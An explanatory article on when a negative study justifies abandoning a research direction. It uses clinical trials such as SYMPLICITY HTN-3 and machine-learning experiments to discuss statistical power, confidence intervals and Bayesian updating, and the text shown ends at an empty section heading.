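# Abandoning a Research Direction Too Early After One Negative Study

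## What it means to abandon a research direction too early

Premature abandonment means stopping work on an idea when the evidence available at the time still justified more testing. It is usually triggered by a disappointing study. For example, a large trial shows no benefit from a treatment, funders and researchers move on, and nobody works on the idea until someone finds a reason to try it again, perhaps decades later. The opposite error is continuing after the evidence weighs against an idea, which wastes money and careers and, in medicine, can injure people. Both errors also occur in laboratory science and AI safety research, but medicine has the fullest records and is the source of most of the vocabulary.

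### The idea, the version and the study

Funnell and Rogers (2011), in *The Essence of Program Theory*, imagine a public programme that delivers seven apples a week to each participant, based on the proverb about an apple a day. The *research direction* is the general idea that eating more fruit improves health. Many projects could pursue it, with pears or oranges, in schools or in care homes. Delivering seven apples a week is one *version* of the idea. In the *study* that tests this version, some people get the apples, others go on a waiting list, and evaluators later compare the health of the two groups.

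The people on the waiting list form the *control group*, and their health shows what would have happened without the apples. If a lottery decides who gets apples and who waits, the study is a *randomized trial*, and only luck can make the groups differ at the start. The *endpoint* is the outcome researchers use to judge success, such as a score for physical health after a year, and careful researchers choose it before they see any data. A *baseline* is the existing or simpler method that the new one has to beat, such as a cheap vitamin tablet, since apples could improve health and still do no better than the tablet.

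If the two groups end the year equally healthy, the apples may have arrived unripe or not at all, or people may have left them uneaten. People may also have eaten them without their vitamin C levels rising, or their vitamin C may have risen without improving their health. Funnell and Rogers count undelivered apples as a failure of implementation, which is not evidence about whether eating apples improves health. If people ate the apples and got no healthier, the theory is at fault, but it is only one of several. The benefit might come from eating fewer doughnuts, or from quercetin, a chemical in apple skin that red onions also contain, and a failed apple programme doesn't test whether onions would help.

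An evaluator who measured only health at the end of the year cannot tell these explanations apart. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result* (2019) describes how researchers prepared for this problem in the 3D trial, which tested a way of caring for patients with several illnesses in general practice. They gathered data on how the practices delivered the care and analysed it before they knew the trial's result. The distinction between an intervention and its delivery matters just as much when doctors treat high blood pressure by cutting nerve signals to the kidney, where the idea is separate from any particular catheter used to carry it out.

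### What a negative result can mean

A *negative result* is a failure to find the benefit that a study set out to find. López-Cano and Garcia-Alamino (2026), in *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery*, remind surgeons that a trial that fails to show one operation is better than another has not shown that the two are equally good. Showing equivalence requires a different trial design. There may be no real difference between the operations, or the trial may have enrolled too few patients or ended follow-up before the hernias came back.

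To tell these situations apart, a reader needs the smallest worthwhile benefit and the margin of error around the result, usually a 95% confidence interval. The interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data. If the whole interval lies below the smallest worthwhile benefit, the study has ruled that benefit out, at least for the version of the treatment tested and the patients studied. If the interval still includes a worthwhile benefit, the result is inconclusive. If the whole interval lies below zero, the new treatment did worse than its comparison, which is evidence of harm or at least of inferiority.

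Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, discuss a British trial that compared counselling plus ordinary care from a general practitioner with ordinary care alone for patients with chronic depression. The investigators wanted counselling to lower scores on a depression questionnaire by at least 3.5 points. After 12 months the counselled patients scored 1.18 points higher, with an interval running from 1.56 points lower to 3.92 points higher. Even the favourable end of that range falls well short of 3.5, so the trial ruled out the benefit the investigators wanted. Dent and Raftery label the result "inconclusive in favour of control" because it leaves open whether counselling made patients worse by an important amount. The result is still a fairly strong reason to stop working on this version of counselling.

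They sorted 85 comparisons this way, from 51 trials funded by one public programme in the UK, and set them beside an earlier review of 654 comparisons from US National Cancer Institute trials. The comparisons without a statistically significant benefit divide as follows.

| Result | UK programme | US cancer trials |
|---|---|---|
| Control treatment significantly better | 4 | 45 |
| Important difference ruled out in both directions | 19 | 12 |
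| Worthwhile benefit ruled out, important disadvantage still possible | 11 | 119 |
| Worthwhile benefit still possible | 35 | 302 |
| Total without a significant benefit | 69 | 478 |

About half of the British negative results, and 63% of the American ones, were inconclusive. A researcher who gave up after reading "no significant benefit" would often have done so before the question was settled. One British trial supplied 12 of the comparisons, but counting that trial as two comparisons still leaves the proportion at half. Only 18 of the 51 British trials enrolled as many people as planned.

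"Still possible" is a weak standard, and some of these treatments surely do nothing. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (October 2026) calculates, for 130 negative trials, the probability that the treatment is better than the control. That probability was above 90% for 23 of the 113 outcomes reported as ratios, and it remained above 90% for 20 of those when the calculation started from a heavily sceptical assumption. However, "better" here includes improvements too small for a patient to notice.

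When a study finds evidence of harm, the case for a larger trial has to be much stronger than when it only finds no benefit. López-Cano and Garcia-Alamino cite a randomized trial of keyhole hernia repair in which fixing the mesh in place did not reduce early recurrence, raised costs and was associated with more chronic pain. If the trial had only failed to show a benefit, a larger one might have been reasonable, but participants in the larger trial would also have to bear the added pain.

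### Judging the decision by what people knew

Whether an idea is true and whether it deserves more work are separate questions. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, take this distinction from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. A scientist can think an idea is probably false and still have good reason to run another experiment, if the experiment is cheap and a success would matter a lot. Continental drift is a plausible example. The objections of the day gave geologists reason not to accept Alfred Wegener's account, but it was arguably still worth working on.

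Duerr and Fischer treat the decision to pursue an idea as an investment under uncertainty. They weigh the expected gain in knowledge, which depends on how valuable the possible findings are and how likely the work is to reach them, against the time, effort and money required. They doubt that anyone can usually reduce this to a calculation, but the comparison has some clear consequences. A direction can stop being worth pursuing without any negative results, because a rival project now offers more for the same money. A test can also be worth running whatever its result. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or excluded it. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that experiments need to be assessed separately from the theory behind them. After a negative result, the practical decision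 is often whether there is a next experiment worth the resources it would take.

This is why the definition of premature abandonment refers to the evidence *then available*. If a large, well-run trial rules out any worthwhile effect of a drug, the company is right to drop it, even if chemists find a way ten years later to get the compound into the right tissue and it then works. A team that drops a treatment after one small, inconclusive trial, with a cheap follow-up ready to go, has stopped too soon, even if nobody ever returns to the treatment and even if the follow-up would have failed.

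People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, with the odds stated. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but has an 8% risk of killing him. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70. Yet when asked, participants said that outcomes should not count in such judgements. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the effect again with 692 online participants.

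Baron and Hershey allow an exception when someone judging a decision does not know what the decision-maker knew, because the outcome is then a legitimate clue to it. Anyone looking back at an old scientific dispute is often in that position. The later success of an idea is then a reason to look for promising signs that people ignored at the time, but it is not a substitute for finding them.

### Two errors, one of them hard to see

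| Error | Who bears the cost | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a sound idea | Future patients or users who go without the benefit; researchers who had staked their careers on it | Only if someone resumes the work |
| Keeping an unsound idea | Participants in further studies; funders; other projects that could have used the money and staff | Further studies keep producing evidence against it, provided researchers publish them |

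The table classifies decisions by whether the idea is sound, which nobody knows for certain when they decide. So a person can make either error even when their decision was reasonable.

Researchers do not guard against the two errors equally within a single study either. Arslan and Zenker (2024), in *Cohen’s Convention, the Seriousness of Errors, and the Body of Knowledge*, discuss a common convention in behavioural science under which researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. The second figure corresponds to a statistical power of 80%, where power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a stated size. Fiedler, Kutzner and Krueger (2012), in *The Long Way From α-Error Control to Validity Proper*, argue that missed effects are often the more serious problem in that field, although debate has centred on false alarms. They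 recommend generating and testing more rival hypotheses, because statistical rigour in testing one hypothesis cannot reveal a better one that nobody has thought of.

A deeper cause of the difference in visibility is that people who overrate an option keep trying it and learn from the results that they were wrong, while people who underrate it stop trying it and so never find out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that testing an option less is enough to produce the bias, even if people don't give it up altogether.

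Denrell's example is easy to follow. An option is worth exactly zero on average, and individual results scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice. If those two results average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Then the learner averages everything. After a good start of +1, the ten further results dilute the early luck, and the expected final average is 1/6. After a bad start of −1, a single further result dilutes very little, and the expected final average is −2/3. Taking all possible starts together, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners finish below zero, though none of them made a mistake in arithmetic. With $k$ first trials, $h$ more after a good start, $l$ more after a bad one and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected error is

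$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

The error grows with the noise $\sigma$ and shrinks with the number of trials. Bayesian reasoning, which gives small samples less weight, removes the error on average across learners. But when prior beliefs and results are both normally distributed, most learners' estimates are still too low, and a minority with estimates well above the average offset them.

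Denrell models a single learner drawing numbers, not a research field. Still, a young research direction has few studies and noisy ones, and the bias is largest under those conditions. By the same formula, learners who test more after a bad start than after a good one end up too optimistic, which can describe a team that answers every failure with another attempt. Some evidence against unsound ideas is also hidden because researchers leave negative results unpublished. López-Cano and Garcia-Alamino point out that other groups may then repeat the same failed intervention on new patients.

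Famous examples of premature abandonment are limited evidence, because an idea becomes a known case only if somebody returned to it and it worked. Sound ideas that nobody revived are therefore missing, as are the ideas that researchers were right to drop. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, call the known cases "quite rare" and name Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers as the most prominent. They explain the rarity by saying that scientists seldom all give up an idea together; usually some keep pursuing it, which leads to a controversy. That may well be right, but counting known cases cannot show whether it is, because an idea that everyone dropped for good would not be among them.

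The famous cases show that a sound idea can lie idle for decades, but not how often this happens or how likely it is that the next negative result is mistaken. A researcher who thinks of Wegener after a bad result is comparing the project with a handful of ideas that were later vindicated. To estimate a rate, someone would have to pick a set of research directions before knowing how they turned out, then follow all of them. The British trials that Dent and Raftery reviewed partly meet this requirement, because the programme published every trial whatever its result, but the review recorded what the trials found, not what researchers did next.

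A researcher with a negative result therefore has to judge it on its own details, and the order of the checks matters. It makes sense to start with how far one study of that size and quality should lower anyone's confidence, then ask whether it tested the idea or only one version of it, and then whether the failure counts against related projects. If other researchers no longer publish on the idea, it makes sense to find out whether they kept testing it or merely stopped, before treating their silence as further evidence. The case for ending the work deserves the same scrutiny, since some negative results should end it. The researcher can then choose between stopping, pausing, redesigning and continuing.

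## How much one negative result should lower confidence

The more likely a study was to succeed if the idea was sound, the more a negative result should lower confidence in that idea. Statistical power measures this likelihood, and it drops quickly as the effect gets smaller. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 points has only a 29% chance of detecting one that lowers it by 5.

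### Reading the interval instead of the p-value

Reports of negative results usually lead with a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. By convention, researchers call a result "not significant" when the p-value is above 0.05. A reader can't tell from this how much benefit is still possible.

Suppose doctors would use a new blood pressure drug only if it lowered pressure by at least 5 points more than a placebo. A large trial of one drug finds a drop of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval running from a rise of 2 points to a drop of 4. A small trial of another drug finds a drop of 5 points, with an interval running from a rise of 10 to a drop of 20. Both trials have a p-value of about 0.50, but only the large one rules out a worthwhile benefit. The small trial's result is compatible with anything from serious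 harm to a large improvement.

A negative result can fail to rule out a benefit, even in a trial with good power. In a trial with 80% power to detect a 10-point drop, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on each side of the estimate. If the trial observes a drop of 5 points, the interval runs from a rise of 2 to a drop of 12, so the result is not significant but is still compatible with a 10-point drop. If the drug does lower pressure by 10 points, the trial will be negative 20% of the time, but the interval will include only drops smaller than 10 points, or rises, about 2.5% of the time. A reader who checks the interval will therefore recognise most false negatives as inconclusive.

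An effect smaller than the one the investigators planned for may still be worth having. If the same trial observes no difference, its interval still extends to a drop of 7 points. That rules out the 10-point drop the investigators hoped for, but not the 5-point drop that would satisfy doctors.

*The Primary Outcome Fails* (Pocock and Stone, 2016), a guide for people running clinical trials, describes one negative result that left little hope of a benefit and another that left room for a large one. In a trial of stroke patients, the rate of strokes, heart attacks and other vascular deaths was 2% higher on terutroban than on aspirin, with a confidence interval from 6% lower to 12% higher. An early trial of bisoprolol for heart failure found a death rate 20% lower than on placebo, but it had only 621 patients, and the interval ran from 44% lower to 15% higher. The sponsors then ran a trial with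 2,647 patients, which found a death rate 34% lower, a figure within the first trial's interval.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, want researchers to stop calling trials that find no significant difference "negative", because the word suggests that there is no difference. They cite a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injections that seal the vein as treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. They then concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

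Altman and Bland's other example is treatment with clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a significant benefit, but when reviewers combined the data, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment's value.

### How often negative trials are too small

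In *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, Freiman and colleagues (1978) re-examined 71 negative trials to see whether each had enough patients to detect a 25% or 50% improvement with a probability above 90%. They also calculated a 90% confidence interval for each trial.

| | 25% improvement | 50% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with more than a 10% risk of missing it | 67 of 71 | 50 of 71 |
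| Trials whose interval still allowed it | 57 of 71 | 34 of 71 |

Almost half of the trials, which dated from 1960 to 1977, could not exclude a 50% improvement, which would be a remarkable result for most treatments. In *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994) examined trials in three leading journals between 1975 and 1990 and found that statistical power did not consistently increase. Of 70 negative trials with a simple two-group design, 16% had at least 80% power to detect a 25% difference, and 36% had at least 80% power to detect a 50% difference.

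More recent evidence from top journals is quite different. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, collected 169 non-significant main results that six general medical journals published in 2021. In 77% of them, the 95% confidence interval excluded the benefit that the investigators had used to plan the trial. They also calculated a likelihood ratio for each result, comparing how well two hypotheses predicted the data: that the treatment does nothing, and that it has the planned effect. The data favoured no effect by more than 100 to 1 in 52% of cases and favoured the planned effect in 9%.

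These findings weigh against answering every negative trial with "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". But trials in journals of this rank are not a typical sample, and the planned effect is optimistic. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron acknowledge that investigators may exaggerate the planned effect to justify a trial they can afford. A trial can decisively rule out an exaggerated benefit without ruling out a smaller, useful one.

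van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, studied a much broader set of 23,551 trials from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews. They estimate that the median trial had only 13% power to detect the treatment's true effect, and that 12% of trials reached 80%. This doesn't mean that the typical trial had a 13% chance of detecting a worthwhile benefit. Many treatments have tiny effects, and a trial with little chance of detecting a tiny effect can still be large enough to rule out a valuable one.

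The same estimates are useful when a negative study follows a promising one. If the first trial had a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, an exact repeat has only a 37% chance of reaching significance in the same direction, though the original estimate still points in the right direction 95% of the time. The first result also tends to exaggerate the effect, so a team that uses it to plan the second study will probably enrol too few people. A single failed replication is therefore to be expected in many such cases.

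### Working out the change in confidence

Bayes' rule combines a study's power with how plausible the idea was beforehand. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas once each, and 30% of the ideas are sound. Each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 ideas are sound, so a researcher is 30% confident in any one of them. If 20% of the sound ideas fail a test, that gives 60 negative results. If 95% of the 700 unsound ideas fail, that gives another 665. Sound ideas then account for 60 of the 725 negative results, so one negative result should lower the researcher's confidence in an idea from 30% to about 8%.

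If the test has only 30% power, 210 of the sound ideas fail and the number of unsound failures stays at 665. Confidence is then 210/875, or 24%, so the negative result has hardly changed anything. In general, with a prior probability $p$, power $w$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$,

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{negative})=\frac{p(1-w)}{p(1-w)+(1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

The octreotide trial is the extreme case. Altman and Bland put its chance of reaching significance at 5% if the worthwhile difference existed, the same as the usual false-positive rate. With 5% power, the formula leaves confidence at exactly 30%, so the trial's failure to reach significance gave no information about whether that difference existed.

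The 30% starting point is an illustration. Someone who was 70% confident in the idea would still be 33% confident after a negative result from the study with 80% power. So two people can read the same study correctly and disagree about what to do next.

These figures assume that the study gave the idea a fair test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the version tested was inadequate, for example because the dose was too low, and that an inadequate version succeeds only at the 5% false-positive rate. Of the 300 sound ideas, 150 are tested in an adequate version, and 30 of those fail. The other 150 are tested in an inadequate version, and about 142 fail. Sound ideas now produce about 172 negative results and unsound ones still produce 665, so confidence falls only to about 21%. The study has 80% power for an adequate version but only a 42.5% chance overall of detecting a sound idea.

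A second negative result lowers confidence further, but how much depends on whether the researchers used the same version again. The table shows each step, starting from 30% confidence in every case.

| Result | Probability if the idea is sound | Probability if it is unsound | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One negative, 80% power, adequate version | 0.20 | 0.95 | 8.3% |
| One negative, 30% power, adequate version | 0.70 | 0.95 | 24.0% |
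| One negative, 80% power, version may be inadequate | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.575 | 0.95 | 20.6% |
| Two negatives, same version | 0.5 × 0.20² + 0.5 × 0.95² = 0.471 | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 18.3% |
| Two negatives, independent versions | 0.575² = 0.331 | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 13.6% |

The last column is calculated by multiplying the second column by 0.3 and the third by 0.7, then dividing the first product by the sum of both. In the last row, "independent" means the second version has its own 50% chance of being adequate, whatever was wrong with the first.

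Repeating the same version does little to lower confidence. If the idea is sound, the first failure raises the chance that the version was inadequate from 50% to 83%, and an inadequate version will nearly always fail again. After five negatives with the same version, confidence is 17.7%, and no number of repeats can take it below 17.6%. Five negatives with independent versions would take it to 3.4%.

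Real studies usually fall between these cases. Several trials may test different drugs but all enrol patients whose disease is too advanced, or all measure an outcome that the treatment couldn't change within a year. Three negative stroke trials published in 2013 shared such weaknesses, including the use of early devices for removing clots. A reader who treats such trials as independent will lower their confidence too far.

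The allowance for an inadequate version is also easy to abuse. A researcher who decides after the failure that the version was 90% likely to be inadequate can remain 28% confident in the idea. If they held that view beforehand, they ran a study with a 12.5% chance of detecting a sound idea, and it is fair to ask why they ran it. It is much safer to write down the estimate of inadequacy before seeing the result.

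### Finding the numbers to put in

Pocock and Stone list twelve questions to ask when a trial misses its main endpoint. Several help with these estimates, including some about power, which depends on the choice of endpoint as well as the number of patients. In a trial of pioglitazone for type 2 diabetes, the main endpoint combined deaths, heart attacks and strokes with other events such as leg amputations. The drug group had 514 events and the placebo group 572, which was not a significant difference. Counting only deaths, heart attacks and strokes gave 301 against 358, a significant difference. Pocock and Stone think the extra events added noise that hid a possible effect.

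Pocock and Stone also ask whether the investigators chose suitable patients and doses and ran the trial properly, since failures there make it more likely that the version tested was inadequate. They also ask whether similar trials have succeeded. One trial of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in people with type 2 diabetes found 10% fewer cardiovascular events, with a confidence interval from 27% fewer to 12% more. Other trials of drugs in the same class had worked, and a larger atorvastatin trial in similar patients found a 37% reduction. Pocock and Stone suggest that the negative result may have been due to chance.

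Apparent benefits in subgroups, secondary endpoints and alternative analyses call for more caution. A team that tests a useless treatment in twelve independent ways, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 46% chance of at least one significant result. Pocock and Stone find it hard to think of any apparent subgroup benefit in a negative trial that a later trial confirmed. They are also wary of biological arguments, because almost every treatment that reaches a large trial already has encouraging laboratory and early clinical data.

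When the full result is available, using the likelihood ratio is better than treating all negative results the same. Two trials in Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's sample show why. Adding celecoxib to standard treatment for colon cancer reduced the rate of recurrence or death by 11%, with an interval from 24% lower to 3% higher. A new heart failure programme reduced the rate of bad outcomes by 12%, with an interval from 26% lower to 5% higher. These results are almost identical, but the cancer researchers had planned for a 21% reduction and the heart researchers for 30%. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1 for celecoxib and 9.6 in favour of no effect for the heart failure programme. Someone who initially gave each planned effect a 30% chance should lower that to 29% for celecoxib and about 4% for the heart failure programme.

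A negative result can even raise confidence. In a trial of surgery on fetuses with a hole in the diaphragm, survival was 27% higher with surgery, and the interval ran from 1% lower to 63% higher. The investigators had planned for a 36% improvement, and the data were five times as likely under that effect as under no effect. A researcher who was 30% confident before the trial should therefore be 68% confident after it. This calculation compares only two possible effects, so the researcher still has to check whether the interval includes smaller benefits that would be worth having.

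### The same weaknesses in machine learning

Machine learning researchers often have too few training runs. Each run begins with a random seed, a number that fixes random elements such as the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The same method can produce a good model with one seed and a poor one with another.

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained vision models on computer-generated scenes that an algorithm had selected for difficulty, then searched for the scene on which each model made its largest error. On one task, estimating which way a surface faces, the worst error averaged 27 degrees over five seeds for their method, against 37 to 43 degrees for the three strongest baselines. None of the differences was statistically significant, because one of their method's seeds produced an error of 44 degrees while the other four ranged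 from 19 to 28.

They estimated that five seeds gave them only 33% power to detect a baseline error 1.5 times as large as their own, and that fifteen seeds would give 84%. When they ran fifteen seeds, the method beat every baseline, with p-values no higher than 0.002. The size of the advantage had barely changed, since standard training's error was 1.63 times the method's in the first experiment and 1.62 times in the second. Rerunning only disappointing experiments gives a method extra chances to succeed, but these p-values are low enough that one extra chance matters little.

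The number of seeds a study needs rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. For 90% power, each method needs about $21\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models that reason in Greek, reports a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. At that level of noise, researchers need about 11 seeds per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. A study with three seeds could easily miss either difference.

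More test questions cannot make up for too few training runs, because all the answers from one trained model are affected by the same luck in training. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement methods for AI models, describes a comparison between methods that reversed when the researchers added two training seeds and tested on 175 matched problems. Pooling the answers from the added seeds gave a p-value of 0.0076, but the researchers declined to rely on it because they had only three seeds in all.

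A short test adds noise of its own. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models repeatedly, changing only the random seed used to generate answers, and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests, a mathematics competition, had only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raised the score by about 3 points. Longer tests help, but *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on one public ranking were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) had already found that underpowered experiments were widespread in language research.

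Safety tests are especially weak when the failures they look for are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, there is a 59% chance that the test finds none. If a safety method halves that rate, the chance is 77%. The test would usually find no harmful answers even without the method, so the method would look useless. If both rates were ten times higher, finding no harmful answers would favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1, so the same test can be adequate for more common failures.

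Adding seeds and prompts also doesn't change the model or dataset. If a method fails on one model with fifty seeds, the researchers have measured its effect precisely, but only on that model. Similarly, five datasets labelled by another AI system may all contain the same labelling errors. In the earlier calculation, these count as repeated tests of one version of the idea. A researcher would usually learn more about the idea itself from a few runs on a different model and a dataset from another source.

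## Whether the study tested the idea or one version of it

A negative result should lower confidence in an idea much less if the version tested may have been inadequate. A researcher who discounts a negative result for this reason has to justify doing so, and five checks help.

1. Did the subjects receive the intervention as intended? The best evidence is a measurement of the step between treatment and outcome, such as a scan showing whether a blocked artery reopened.
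2. Did the study enrol the right subjects? Removing a clot can't help a patient who has no clot within reach.
3. Was the endpoint suitable? The treatment must be able to change it before the study ends, and the threshold for success must be low enough for a useful effect to pass.
4. Was the comparison fair? A control group that gets its treatment an hour sooner has an advantage, and so does a treatment group whose members know they had the real procedure.
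5. Was the technology out of date by the time the results appeared?

Any earlier positive studies need the same checks, because a flaw can inflate a result as easily as hide one. In two cases from medicine, researchers blamed a negative result on the version tested rather than the idea, and later trials of a better version succeeded. Their explanation is much better supported in the second case than in the first.

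### Renal denervation and its early results

Nerves in the walls of the kidney's arteries carry signals between the kidney and the brain that help keep blood pressure high. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons cut nerves of this type in patients with severe high blood pressure. The operation worked for some, but patients' blood pressure often dropped sharply when they stood, and surgeons abandoned it. Renal denervation is a less drastic version of the same idea. A doctor passes a catheter from the groin into the kidney's arteries and burns the nerves through the artery wall with radio-frequency energy.

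The first trials reported very large effects. In SYMPLICITY HTN-2, a randomized trial of 106 patients, systolic pressure (the upper reading) fell by 32 mmHg in the treated group and rose by 1 mmHg in the control group. The control patients had no procedure, so everyone knew who had been treated. The device company Medtronic paid $800 million for the firm that made the catheter, and more than ten companies developed their own systems. European doctors performed 15,000 to 20,000 procedures in less than four years.

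Medtronic then funded a much stricter trial, SYMPLICITY HTN-3, to win approval in the United States. *A Controlled Trial of Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension* (Bhatt, Kandzari and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. The trial enrolled 535 patients whose systolic pressure was at least 160 mmHg despite three or more drugs. Of these, 364 had the procedure and 171 had a sham, in which doctors inserted a catheter and took X-ray images of the arteries but left the nerves alone. The patients and the staff who measured their blood pressure did not know who was in which group. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 14.1 mmHg with denervation and 11.7 mmHg with the sham. The difference was 2.4 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6.9 mmHg advantage for denervation to a 2.1 mmHg advantage for the sham.

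Medtronic had already announced the failure in January 2014, as CardioExchange's *Pivotal Renal Denervation Trial Fails to Show Efficacy* (2014) reported. Covidien, a rival manufacturer, pulled out the same month, and most of the other companies stopped or reconsidered their programmes. In *Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension*, an editorial published with the full results, Messerli and Bangalore (2014) wrote that the trial "brings the renal-denervation train to a grinding halt". They ended, in a line people quote less often, by saying that it may be time to turn the page on the treatment but not to close the book.

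The negative trial showed that the early estimates were far too high. Patients entered HTN-2 and HTN-3 with almost the same average pressure, 178 and 180 mmHg, and Messerli and Bangalore considered the catheter the same. But the control groups differed strikingly. Their pressure rose by 1 mmHg in HTN-2, which was open, and fell by nearly 12 in HTN-3, which was blinded. Some of that fall would have happened without any procedure. Doctors enrol patients on days when their readings are high, so later readings tend to be lower, and patients under close observation may take their pills more reliably.

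Sceptics had expected this. *Size of blood pressure reduction from renal denervation* (Howard, Nowbar and Francis, 2013) compared readings taken in a doctor's office with readings from a cuff that patients wear for 24 hours. In drug trials without randomization or blinding, blood pressure fell 5.6 mmHg more in the office readings than in the 24-hour readings. In randomized, blinded drug trials, there was no such gap. Denervation trials had a much wider gap, with average falls of about 27 mmHg in the office and 16 over 24 hours, and the researchers predicted that better trials would find office falls "nearer 13".

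Francis said in CardioExchange's *Realistic Expectations for Renal Denervation* (2013) that people would be "severely disappointed", although he still expected a real effect of 10 to 15 mmHg. Blood pressure in HTN-3's denervation group fell by 14.1 mmHg, close to his prediction, but it fell by most of that amount in the sham group too. So even the best-known sceptics had overestimated the effect of denervation itself.

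### The five checks applied to SYMPLICITY HTN-3

Nobody knows how many of the patients' nerves the doctors destroyed, because no test for this was easy to use in a large trial. The catheter's single electrode burned one spot at a time, so the doctor had to move it to cover all sides of the artery. According to Medical Xpress (2014), only 19 patients received a spiral of four burns in both arteries. Blood pressure fell 5 to 14 mmHg more in patients who received 11 or more burns than in similar patients in the sham group, while those who received ten or fewer had no advantage.

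We would expect that pattern if the procedure works but many doctors did it poorly. However, the trial did not assign the number of burns at random, and patients whose arteries are easy to treat may differ in other ways. Bhatt and colleagues also found no significant difference between doctors who had performed at least five procedures in the trial and those who had done fewer. Kandzari, who led the later analysis, said in Healio's *SYMPLICITY HTN-3 substudy identifies predictors of BP response* (2014) that it was wrong to see the result as strictly a technical failure, and that no single factor explained it.

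The choice of patients is harder to assess. Healio reports that among Black patients, blood pressure fell by 15.5 mmHg with denervation and 17.8 with the sham. Among the other patients, it fell by 15.2 with denervation and 8.6 with the sham. The two groups therefore responded nearly the same after denervation and differed mainly after the sham. The largest drop, 21.9 mmHg, was in Black sham patients who were taking drugs that widen blood vessels. PACE-CME's *Post hoc analyses of SYMPLICITY HTN-3 shed light on potential source* (2014) suggests that their treatment, or how they took their pills, may have changed during the trial.

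This may be true, but it is a subgroup finding in a negative trial. The test for a difference in effect by race gave a p-value of 0.09, and the investigators ran eight such tests. Messerli (2014), in *Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension: Dead or Alive?*, pointed out that the apparent subgroup benefits were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The endpoint was also a problem, though it gets less attention than the burns. To succeed, denervation had to beat the sham by significantly more than 5 mmHg, not just by more than zero. If the true advantage had been exactly 5 mmHg, the trial would have succeeded less than 5% of the time. Given the trial's margin of error, the true advantage had to be about 11 mmHg for an 80% chance of success. Inflated early results had led the investigators to expect 30 mmHg, so that target seemed easy, and they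 designed a trial that was almost certain to fail if the true effect was modest but useful.

Critics are also right that office readings are unreliable. The standard deviation of the changes was about 25 mmHg in the office and 16 mmHg over 24 hours. But the trial also measured 24-hour pressure, and the advantage for denervation was 2.0 mmHg, with an interval from 5.0 in its favour to 1.1 against it. Using the 24-hour readings instead would not have shown a clear benefit.

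The comparison was the trial's main strength, but about 40% of patients changed their medication before the six-month reading. The doctors considered most of these changes medically necessary. The changes could have made a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but the investigators found no sign that denervation worked better in patients whose medication stayed the same.

Later catheters with several electrodes burn all sides of the artery more evenly. The older catheter may explain why the effect in HTN-3 was small, but it can't explain why open trials using essentially the same device reported an effect more than ten times larger.

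### What the redesigned trials found

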